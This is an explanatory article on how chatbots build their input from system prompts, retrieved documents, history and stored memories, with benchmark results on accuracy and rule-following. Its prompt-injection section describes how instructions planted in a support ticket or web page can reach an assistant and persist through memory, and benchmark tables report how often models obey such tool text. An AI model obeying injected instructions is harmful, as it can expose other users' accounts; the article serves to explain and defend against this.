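# System prompts, retrieval and persistent memory added to a language model: effects on answer quality, speed, cost and security

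## How a chat application builds the text a model reads

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude combine such a model with ordinary software that assembles the text the model receives. When a user types a question, the software may put the developer's standing instructions before it and add passages from a company's documents, the earlier part of the conversation and notes from conversations weeks ago. The user usually sees only the question and the answer. The extra text can make the answer better or worse, takes time and money to process, and gives people other than the user a way to influence the answer.

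Software has to supply all this because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and answering a question does not change them. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface that other programs use to access Claude as "stateless", meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation again with every new message. In the guide's example, the first request contains only the greeting "Hello, Claude" and comes to 12 tokens, the small units of text in which models work. The second asks Claude to describe language models and comes to 30 tokens because it also includes the greeting and Claude's reply.

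OpenAI describes its text-generation requests as "independent and stateless" too. Both companies can also store a conversation on their servers, so that the developer needs to send only the newest message. In Anthropic's version, which is still in testing, a conversation expires five minutes after its last request, while OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default. The earlier text still goes to the model with each request, and OpenAI bills all of it as input every time.

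A token is often a whole short word or a piece of a longer one. The context window is all the text, counted in tokens, that a model can read when it produces an answer, and every model has a maximum. OpenAI counts the answer towards that maximum, along with any reasoning text the model generates first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. All four of the latest Claude models have windows of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

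After the first stage of training, on a very large collection of text, a model only continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it might answer, or it might write four more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Researchers call this a base model. Companies then train it on example conversations until it reliably responds as an assistant, a step known as chat tuning. The useful baseline for an application is the bare model, meaning a chat-tuned model that receives only the user's question.

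### A help-desk assistant, one layer at a time

Suppose a company wants an assistant for its internal IT help desk. An employee writes that her laptop hasn't connected to the office network since she changed her password, and asks what to do. Her question takes 50 tokens. A model given only this question can offer sensible general advice from its training, but it has no information about which network software the company uses or whom she should call.

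The developers first add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's messages. They use it to tell the model that it works for the help desk, which problems to pass to a human and what tone to take. Their prompt is 1,000 tokens long, or two and a half pages. The software sends it with every request, and the employee does not see it.

The next layer is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to the question and places them in the context window before the model answers. The company cuts its manuals and old support tickets into chunks of 500 tokens each. A separate, smaller model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. When the employee's question arrives, the software computes an embedding for it and looks for the closest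 matches. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the question and the chunk. The numerator multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the products, and the denominator corrects for their lengths as vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question is (0.8, 0.6), a chunk at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and a chunk at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0. Because the score compares embeddings, a page headed "Restoring remote access after a credential update" can rank high even if it shares almost no words with the employee's question. The software pastes the five best chunks, 2,500 tokens in all, into the request.

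Patrick Lewis and colleagues named RAG in a 2020 paper, in which they joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia and trained parts of the two together. Most applications now skip the joint training and just insert the retrieved text into the request. Either way, the company can correct a manual without retraining the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Memory in Large Language Models*, that researchers disagree on whether retrieved documents count as external memory or as context. In the help-desk example, a chunk is external memory while it is stored in a database, and it becomes context when the software copies it into the request. Only the copy can affect the answer.

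The employee has been talking to the assistant for a while, and the conversation history, meaning the earlier turns of the current conversation, has reached 8,000 tokens, or 20 pages. It is the largest part of the request, and it keeps growing. Google's *Manage application history* tells developers that they cannot send an entire long conversation with each call, so their application has to store the messages and select the relevant ones. When a chatbot has "forgotten" something from an hour ago, the application may have left it out of the request. The history also may not be an accurate transcript. Anthropic allows developers to include assistant turns that Claude never produced, and the model has no separate record to check them against.

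The last layer is persistent memory, the records that software keeps outside the model after a session ends and supplies to later sessions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, text in the context window does not become long-term memory by itself, so a program has to save it. The help desk's software might save that this employee uses a Mac and works from home on Fridays. In her next session, it adds 1,000 tokens of such notes to the request.

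Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published MemGPT, an influential early memory design, in 2023. It borrows from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small working memory and its much larger disk. MemGPT treats the context window as the working memory and gives the model commands for saving records outside it and fetching them back. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let the chatbot draw on a user's past conversations as well as saved notes. Anthropic added memory to Claude's business plans in September 2025.

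The complete request now holds 12,550 tokens, about 31 pages. The employee's current question makes up 0.4% of it. One plausible order is this:

| Part, in order | Tokens | Who wrote it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1,000 | The company's developers | Sets the rules, within the model provider's own limits |
| Memories | 1,000 | Software, often a model summarising earlier sessions | Background about the employee, possibly outdated or wrong |
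| Conversation history | 8,000 | The employee and the model, plus anything they pasted or fetched | The employee's turns count as her requests, pasted or fetched text only as information |
| Retrieved chunks | 2,500 | IT staff, software suppliers, anyone who ever filed a ticket | Information only, with no right to give instructions |
| Current question | 50 | The employee | A request to carry out within the developers' rules |

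Applications arrange these parts in different orders. Putting the text that changes least at the front lets the provider reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning. Anthropic lets developers add a system message partway through a conversation for the same reason. The late message has the same authority as the original system prompt, but because it goes at the end, the provider can still reuse its computation for everything before it.

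The last column of the table broadly follows OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, and that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This ranking does not include documents. The 2024 edition instructed models to treat quoted text, attachments and tool output as information rather than as instructions, according to a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The hierarchy remained "fundamentally unchanged" in the October 2026 edition, according to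 Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

Memories are harder to place, since they mix what the employee said with what software concluded about her. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, describes a new passage on this in the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec. A preference the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If the memories suggest that the employee likes short answers but the system prompt requires a full list of safety steps, the model should give her the full list. OpenAI concedes, however, that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" these rules.

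### One sequence of tokens

The gap between rule and behaviour arises because the model receives the whole request as a single sequence of tokens. Developers see the request as a structured list. The first edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, May 2024) defined a conversation as a list of messages, each with one of five roles: platform, developer, user, assistant or tool. Before the model runs, software joins the messages into that sequence, adding special tokens to mark where each message starts and which role it has. The model computes the next token of its answer from the entire sequence, so a sentence in a retrieved chunk passes through the same calculations as a sentence in the system prompt.

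The markers work because of training. Anthropic tells developers that its models are "trained to operate on alternating user and assistant conversational turns". Such training gives a model a strong tendency to answer the user's turns, and further training teaches it to defer to the system prompt. But these learned tendencies vary in strength and can fail on text unlike the training examples.

A model continues a reply that the developer started exactly as it would continue one it had started itself. In another example from Anthropic's guide, the developer asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant and writes the beginning of Claude's reply, up to an opening bracket. The model then supplies the letter C, the correct choice.

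A well-built database program sends its command and the user's data separately, so text typed into the "surname" box never runs as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. A provider can prevent outsiders from inserting genuine marker tokens by converting any imitation into ordinary text, but it cannot guarantee that the model will treat everything between two markers only as data. The instructions and the data are both plain language, and the model has to interpret both.

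### Prompt injection

Attackers exploit this weakness through prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define it as causing a model or application to treat content that an attacker controls as instructions. They distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. An injection may have a jailbreak as its goal, but it may also aim to steal data or misuse a tool without asking for anything that a safety policy forbids.

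In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. An employee might try to get the help-desk assistant to ignore its system prompt, for instance to make it reveal those instructions or skip an identity check. This attack is possible only when the developer and the user want different things. Someone who calls the model directly, with no developer's instructions, can only try to get past the limits that the provider trained into it.

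In an indirect injection, an attacker who may never use the assistant hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the application later adds them to the context window. At the help desk, an outsider could file a support ticket that contains such instructions. The ticket has no effect until an employee asks a question that it matches closely enough to rank among the top five chunks. The model then reads the attacker's instructions along with the employee's question, although the employee has done nothing unusual and cannot see the instructions. If the software saves a note based on that exchange, the instructions may return in later sessions, even after someone has deleted the ticket.

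OpenAI has given this danger more prominence over time. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec mentioned that a model might follow malicious instructions hidden in a website (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, manipulation by third parties was one of three main categories of risk, alongside the model's own failures and harmful instructions from users or developers, according to Mowshowitz's comparison of the two editions.

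The damage an injection can do depends on what the application allows the model to do. Natanzi and Tang stress that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system with permission to write to a database. A help-desk assistant that only answers questions might give an employee bad advice about her laptop. If the assistant can also reset passwords, an attacker who gets one ticket into the collection may be able to reach other people's accounts.

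## What a system prompt changes

A system prompt can hold a model to a task or tone only if the model gives it more weight than later text. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared the applications of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights, because a model might carry out any instruction, whoever wrote it. They proposed training models to rank instructions by source and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict, partly to defend against prompt injection.

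### How models learn the ranking

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on artificial conversations that contained such conflicts. They first trained it to imitate example answers, then used human ratings of its own answers to train it further. For the help desk, one conversation might pair a system prompt that limits the assistant to IT problems with an employee who wants help with her tax return. The example answer would decline. In another, she might ask for a shorter explanation, which breaks no rule, and the example answer would give one. Without such cases, a model could learn to refuse harmless requests too. When a conversation includes a retrieved document, the example answer uses the facts in it and ignores any instructions. A later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026),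 extends the ranking to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that, besides ranking instructions, the Model Spec separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which apply when nobody has asked for anything else. A hint in the conversation is enough to change weak defaults such as tone and format, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. A developer can therefore use the system prompt to set the tone, depth, format and even point of view of the answers.

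The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's AI rulebook leaves most rules as defaults and drops most of the company's own style rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). It also discusses at length how a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. According to Mowshowitz, the model should consider other evidence of what the person wants and ask for clarification when necessary, and it may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step.

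OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the document. Training can lag behind a new version, and no training process covers every situation that users create. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently when the situation changes.

### How often models keep to it

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, measured how far they fall short. It ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios, five times each. In 499 scenarios, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In another 1,824, the conflicting instruction is in text that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. In the remaining scenarios, which contain no conflict, the models passed 96.6% of the system-prompt tests and 98.3% of the tool tests, so the tasks themselves were easy.

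| Model | Kept to the system prompt against the user | Kept to the user's task against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's scores show that a developer can't infer one kind of obedience from the other. Compliance also depends on the type of rule. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but complied with a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time. When the system prompt banned one particular tool, they complied 89.5% of the time. Instructions hidden in tool text often changed the language or format of an answer, where average compliance was 49.8%, but models resisted hidden instructions to close somebody else's support ticket 94.0% of the time.

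*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found that the rules in actual products bear little resemblance to the simple, checkable ones in most benchmarks. The researchers therefore collected prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and a similar site, HuggingChat, and wrote 239 test cases by hand. AdvancedIF, another test set, uses conversations written by experts and counts an answer only if it meets every one of up to 20 criteria. GPT-5, the best model in that 2025 test, passed 77.9%, according to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026).

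### One added line, two results

Suppose the help desk's system prompt forbids the assistant from naming a certain supplier and tells it to ignore attempts to override the rule. The developers then add an instruction to reply with a set refusal if anyone asks for the name. McCauley and colleagues tested additions of this kind on 99 scenarios in which the user asks directly for something forbidden. Qwen 3's pass rate rose from 70.6% to 82.0%, while DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 88.6% to 41.1%.

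The scoring explains part of this. Once the line is added, an answer passes only if it obeys the original rule and also gives the prescribed refusal. Qwen 3 passed more often even though the test had become harder, so it must have obeyed the original rule more often. DeepSeek's pass rate may have dropped because it revealed the secret more often, or because it kept the secret but refused in its own words. A company that only wants the name withheld might be no worse off, but the new line would fail most of the time for a company whose lawyers require the exact sentence.

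Wording can also help without any change in the scoring. When McCauley and colleagues took a plainly stated rule and added clauses against attempts to override it, mean compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. The weakest models gained the most. Qwen 3 rose from 33.1% to 70.6%, while GPT 5.4 started at 98.4% and had almost no room to improve.

By contrast, *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models handle stored memories, found little effect from changing the system prompt. Replacing a prompt based on ChatGPT's with prompts in the style of Claude's and Gemini's shifted failure rates slightly, in no consistent direction. But the replacements were also general-purpose prompts, while McCauley and colleagues rewrote the rule they were scoring. The PersistBench comparison also used only 50 samples, few enough to hide a moderate effect.

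Dong and colleagues, whose work Kutomanov summarises, tested models on several close paraphrases of each task and gave credit only if a model solved all of them. Models lost between 18.3% (GPT-5) and 61.8% of their ordinary scores. This measure exaggerates the effect of wording because it also counts random errors. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each of three variants would pass all three only 86% of the time. The safest conclusion for a developer is that stating a specific rule more clearly can help a lot, especially with a weaker model, but changing the prompt's general style probably won't.

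### Format and tone

Models follow most simple format rules almost perfectly, but do worse when they have to count. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on one rule at a time. The model avoided commas and added a title every time, but it wrote the required number of sentences in 73% of cases and followed a rule on how many times to use a specific character in 62%. Models process text as tokens rather than characters, and they keep no running total as they write. In a similar test on code, GPT-4o always included a licence notice but followed a rule on variable-name length only 79.4% of the time.

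A format rule can also make answers less accurate. Mittal (2026), another study that Kutomanov describes, combined format rules with tasks of increasing difficulty. One model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow a format rule. The harder tasks reduced compliance with the format rules by between 2% and 21%. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer, and repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought it back to at least 90%.

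Tone is harder to score. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, had a language model grade whether answers suited the role the user had assigned. The model gave high grades for tone, but they agreed so poorly with those of three human graders that the researchers did not treat them as quantitative evidence.

### Expert personas

Many system prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert of some kind. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, in *Principled Personas* (2025), measure the benefit as a simple difference:

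expertise advantage = score with the expert persona − score with no persona

They argue that this number should never be negative, because a developer who names the right expertise shouldn't get a worse answer. On factual questions, it tends to be close to zero. According to Ji and colleagues' review of earlier work, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found small, hard-to-predict effects on multiple-choice accuracy. Basil and colleagues (2025) concluded that expert personas "don't improve factual accuracy". Hu and colleagues (2026) found losses on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge and gains on those that depend more on behaviour learned in chat tuning.

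Ji and colleagues found that assigning a model a role can add depth to its answers, a benefit that multiple-choice questions leave no room to show. They took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, removed the role from one copy of each, and continued both versions as simulated conversations of three to five turns. With the role, depth of expertise rose by 18 to 20 percentage points in four Qwen3.5 models and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not gain at all. Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, gained no more than a point, so the results give no sign that the benefit simply fades as models improve.

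In one pair of prompts, the user asked for Python code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Adding the words "as a data scientist" raised the score for depth from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The model described a generic prediction program without those words, but with them it chose methods suited to rare cases and warned that giving a lot of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. In another example, a model asked to write a heart-failure guideline as a cardiologist gave a more expert answer but included a made-up reference.

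All eight models followed explicit constraints less often when they had a persona. The share of answers that met the constraints fell by 17 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 in GPT-5.4 and 30 in Llama 3.3. A program checked the constraints, so a grading model's preferences can't explain the drop, and neither can answer length. Unsupported statistics, names and citations also became more common in most models, but the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. Persona answers are longer, so they contain more specific claims that can be wrong.

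In this study the role appeared in the user's message, so the drawback might differ for a role in a system prompt. Even so, a help-desk developer who wants short answers in a fixed format has little reason to add "You are a senior network engineer".

### Many instructions at once

System prompts tend to grow because developers add a rule each time something goes wrong. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from seven companies on IFScale, a benchmark that asks a model to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, each counted as one instruction. At 500 words, even the best model included only 68%. Some models were almost flawless up to a threshold and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. At around 150 to 200 instructions, models missed those late in the list noticeably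 more often than the early ones.

This limit has since risen a lot. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*). The new models included all 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000. GPT 5.5 stayed at 99% accuracy up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half the words when given 2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half when given 5,000. The test was small, with 92 calls to GPT 5.5, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

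Including a word is one of the easiest things to ask of a model, though, and an average over all the rules hides how often an answer breaks at least one. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its failures are independent, then

P(all n rules followed) = pⁿ

If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of them in 60% of answers when there are ten rules and in less than 2% when there are 80. Even at 99% per rule, more than half of the answers to an 80-rule prompt break at least one rule. Measured results look similar. Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost every answer broke at least one, according to Kutomanov. The number of rules mattered more than the format of the list or whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message, and the best arrangement differed from model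 to model.

Measured compliance also depends on how the answers are checked. In Harada and colleagues' tests with ten instructions, the share of fully compliant answers was 65.7% when a language model judged them but 21.3% when a program checked them. A company that relies on such a judge to test its system prompt could badly overestimate compliance.

Longer lists also contain more rules that conflict with each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that these conflicts are an important cause of the decline. They aren't the only cause, because Kutomanov found a decline even with rules that cannot conflict. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. The model's accuracy stayed at or above 95% up to about 37 or 38 rules.

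Instructions in working products are harder to follow than either kind. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions from real agents, which are applications in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. The instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, some of which apply only under certain conditions. The best model tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely. Those scores predate the 2026 models, and Arize's results suggest that newer models would at least overlook fewer instructions. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting a long task into several with shorter instructions. OpenAI still advises developers, in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, to revisit their prompts and instruction files "to avoid bloated context".

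## What retrieved documents do to accuracy

A system prompt can tell the help-desk assistant how to answer, but it rarely has room for everything the company knows about its network. Retrieval adds those facts when a question needs them. The right passage can help a model answer correctly instead of guessing, but the wrong one may lead it to abandon a correct answer it would have given unaided. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, published effects on accuracy range from a gain of 56 percentage points to a loss of about seven. Most of that spread comes from which documents the researchers used and how they scored the answers.

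### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, retrieval software cuts each document into chunks, and a chunk can lose context from the rest of the document. For example, a paragraph in the help desk's manual may explain how to reset "the client" when only the chapter heading names the program. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested this with questions that referred to a research paper by its first author's surname or a few words of its title. Few paragraphs inside a paper repeat the surname or the title. When the software put titles, abstracts and section labels back around the retrieved paragraphs, four of the five models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, from 0.47 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with 38 questions that is equivalent to only three or four answers.

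The next step, computing an embedding for each chunk, also has a weakness, because texts on the same topic get similar embeddings whether or not they answer the same question. For the employee who can't connect since she changed her password, a ticket about a colleague's password trouble may be a closer match than the page with the fix. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, searched Wikipedia for answers to 2,391 questions that people had typed into Google. For 39% of the questions, none of the top five pages was known to contain the answer.

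When a question comes in, the software compares its embedding with those of the chunks, using the cosine formula given earlier. Many systems scale every embedding to a length of 1 in advance. The denominator of the formula is then always 1, and only the numerator remains:

similarity(q, d) = q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

The search returns the k highest-scoring chunks, called the nearest neighbours. It scores each chunk separately, so it cannot select chunks for how well they complement one another. Banerjee and colleagues used questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. The ten highest-scoring chunks included at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

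Many systems add a slower second check called reranking. The first search compares separately computed embeddings of the question and a chunk, whereas a reranker processes the two together and scores the pair. A reranker can still rank a passage on the right topic above the one with the answer. Ross and colleagues used a reranking model to find the best sentence on a page that contained the answer, and kept about 100 words around it. The excerpt contained the answer in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for even shorter summaries that a large language model wrote for the same questions. An ordinary reranker may well lose fewer answers, because putting whole chunks in order is easier than cutting a long page down to 100 words.

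The software then inserts the top k chunks into the request. A larger k makes it more likely that the answer is among them, but it also adds more irrelevant text. Qwen 3.5 9B, one of the models that Ross and colleagues tested, answered 87.6% of questions correctly when it received only the page with the answer, and 81.3% when four other pages were added. With five copies of the right page it scored 87.7%, so its accuracy fell because of the content of the other pages rather than the length of the input. Mistral Nemo, an older model, lost four points when it received five copies instead of one, and another seven when other pages replaced the four extra copies.

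Finally, a model can overlook a relevant passage in the text it receives. When Banerjee and colleagues hid two relevant lines in a long text and asked models to list every line they relied on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main line 65% of the time and the supporting one 21% of the time. GPT-5 cited each at least 95% of the time. A user who checks a weaker model's citations may therefore find only half of the evidence. Still, asking for citations raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points on the longest texts.

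*A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the failures together reduce accuracy, using 436 questions written from research papers on combustion. Accuracy was 23% without documents, 58% with the five best chunks and 87% with only the passage each question was based on. The 23% is low and the 87% is high partly because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-5 got wrong without the passage and right with it.

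The search found the source passage for 44% of the questions, and accuracy on those questions was about 70%. If the search had always succeeded, and if the questions it missed were no harder than the rest, overall accuracy would have risen from 58% to about 70%. That is still 17 points below the maximum of 87%, apparently because the model also received four other chunks with the right passage. The extra text therefore appears to have lowered accuracy more in this test than failed searches did, by 17 points compared with about 12.

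### Gains minus losses

Documents change answers in both directions, and a simple identity adds up the result. Let p be the share of questions that the bare model answers correctly, r the share of those right answers that it keeps once it has the documents, and c the share of its wrong answers that the documents correct. Then

accuracy with retrieval = p × r + (1 − p) × c

Retrieval raises accuracy only if (1 − p) × c, the gain, is larger than p × (1 − r), the loss.

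In Ross and colleagues' test, Qwen 3.5 9B answered 40.0% of the 2,391 questions correctly without documents (closed-book). Adding documents corrected 1,076 wrong answers, so c, the share of wrong answers corrected, was 0.75. It also spoiled 88 right answers, so r, the share of right answers kept, was 0.91. The identity gives 0.40 × 0.91 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.81, which matches the measured 81.3%. Conditions were favourable because the researchers had made sure that at least one of the five pages contained the answer.

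*M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that accept images on multiple-choice questions about food, traditions and other parts of culture around the world. Another model rated the relevance of the retrieved passages from 1 to 5. When the passages were highly relevant, the models kept 95–100% of the answers they had got right without retrieval and corrected 80–90% of those they had got wrong. When the passages were rated below 2, the models kept only 40–60% of their right answers.

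Gemma 3 27B, the best of the models without documents, answered 74% of one set of questions correctly. Even with the least favourable figures for good passages and the most favourable ones for poor passages, the two cases are far apart:

good retrieval: 0.74 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.80 = 0.91

poor retrieval: 0.74 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 1.00 = 0.70

Even if irrelevant passages corrected every wrong answer, which is impossible, accuracy would still fall below 74%, as the second line shows. A weaker model has fewer correct answers to lose. If it is right on 49% of questions and keeps 60% of those answers, the passages must correct 38% of its mistakes for its accuracy to stay at 49%.

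The link between relevance and success partly results from this study's design, because the model that rated the passages had the right answer and rated whether they helped to reach it. The overall scores don't depend on those ratings, and they show the same pattern. With the better of two search methods that used both the image and the question, Gemma 3 4B improved from 59.2% to 65.0%, while Gemma 3 27B fell from 74.3% to 72.6%. Larger models were less likely to change their own answers, whether those were right or wrong. Translating a perfect piece of evidence from English into languages with little training data lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 32 points.

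Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, seem to contradict this. They trained models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters (weights) and found that the larger ones gained more accuracy from retrieval on most multiple-choice tests. But their largest model is only about the size of the smallest one in *M4-RAG*. The benefit could well peak at an intermediate size, because a very small model may be unable to use a retrieved passage at all and a large one has fewer mistakes to correct.

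Singh and colleagues also tried retrieving passages that a model had already seen in training. For their three largest models, these passages gave 72–92% of the benefit of new ones, measured by the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Retrieval therefore helps even with facts in the training data, because a model may not recall a fact it has seen only once.

### Clean documents and faulty ones

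*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) reports the largest gains. It tested five models on 700 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, under 15 conditions. The models received no documents in one condition and five clean documents in another. Twelve more conditions used documents with one of four kinds of error at one of three levels of severity, and the last drew on the whole mixed collection. The prompt neither told the models to trust the documents nor warned them about errors.

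| Model | Closed-book | Clean documents | Mixed collection | Contradictions | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 82.4% | 51.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 65.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 42.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 74.7% | 31.7% | 27.2% |

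The last two columns are averages over the three levels of severity. In the "wrong facts" condition, the document presents a wrong option as the correct one in the same authoritative tone. Llama then scores about the same as random guessing among four options, and 15 points lower than it does without documents. Every model except Opus scores far below its closed-book score in at least one of the two columns.

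The clean scores are much higher than anyone should expect from a working system. The researchers made each document by having a language model rewrite an exam question, its four options and the correct answer as a short reference article. The collection is therefore close to an answer key, and a score near 100% shows that models can find a plainly stated answer to the exact question they were asked. A help desk's manuals almost never contain an employee's exact question followed by its solution.

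The answers seem to have been hard to remove. Another error condition was supposed to replace the content with uninformative text on the same topic, but Llama still scored between 89% and 97%, more than double its closed-book result, so many of those documents must still have revealed the answer. The mixed collection was therefore probably less harsh than it sounds. About 79% of the chunks the models received from it had some kind of error, but for two of the four kinds, the right answer was often still in the text.

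The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute scores, since all the models received documents from the same collection. Qwen3 scored 4.5 points higher than Opus without documents, but 45 points lower when the documents contained wrong facts. A developer therefore can't judge from a model's general knowledge how often errors in a document will mislead it. The scoring method may account for part of the 4.5-point difference, because the program took the first A, B, C or D in a reply as the answer, but it could hardly explain a gap of 45 points.

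The type of error mattered far more than how blatant it was. The practical danger for the help desk is a page that describes last year's network as if it were current. An attacker who planted such a page would also have to get the search to return it.

### When the bare model does better

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports that clean documents made a model's answers less accurate. The model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory, answered 83.7% of questions correctly without documents and 77.6% with them. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers when it had no documents, but replied that it did not have enough information when given documents that did not mention the team.

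This happened because the prompt told the model to answer only from the documents and to say so if they were insufficient. When Fasolino supplied three true passages on unrelated topics, the model followed these instructions and refused to answer in all 147 runs, since it was not allowed to use what it had learned in training. In the identity, a rule like this sets r to zero whenever the search fails.

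The six-point difference is weak evidence about retrieval in general. It comes from nine of 147 runs, and all 147 covered only 37 different questions, mostly about famous people and places. The two conditions also needed different prompts, because an instruction to answer only from the documents makes no sense when there are none. Questions about a company's internal procedures are very different, because the bare model has never seen those procedures and p is close to zero.

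Altering the documents had a much larger effect. Fasolino changed names, numbers or the word "not" in the retrieved passages. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with the original passages, it failed 36% when one of the three passages was altered and 72% when all three were. In many of these failures the model refused to answer, often while quoting the false detail.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, added passages overturned between 42% and 64% of the answers that had been right. This range excludes the smallest model, which had only 11 right answers to lose. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.5% of questions correctly without passages. With ordinary retrieval, it kept 48.8% of those right answers and corrected 8.0% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell to 15.6%. The prompt was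 not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. In a trial with 200 questions, telling a 3-billion-parameter model it could ignore the passages raised its score only from 12.0% to 12.5%, while the same model scored 19.5% without any passages.

The losses were almost as large even when the passage contained the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 42% of its right answers and corrected only 15% of its wrong ones. Pandey concludes that small models cannot make use of good evidence, but the test may not show this, because it counted a passage as good if the words of the answer appeared anywhere in it. The collection had such a passage for 76% of the questions, though it was only a 2% sample of Wikipedia. A sample that small is unlikely to include the right article that often, so many of the passages probably mentioned "Denmark" or "1889" in some other connection.

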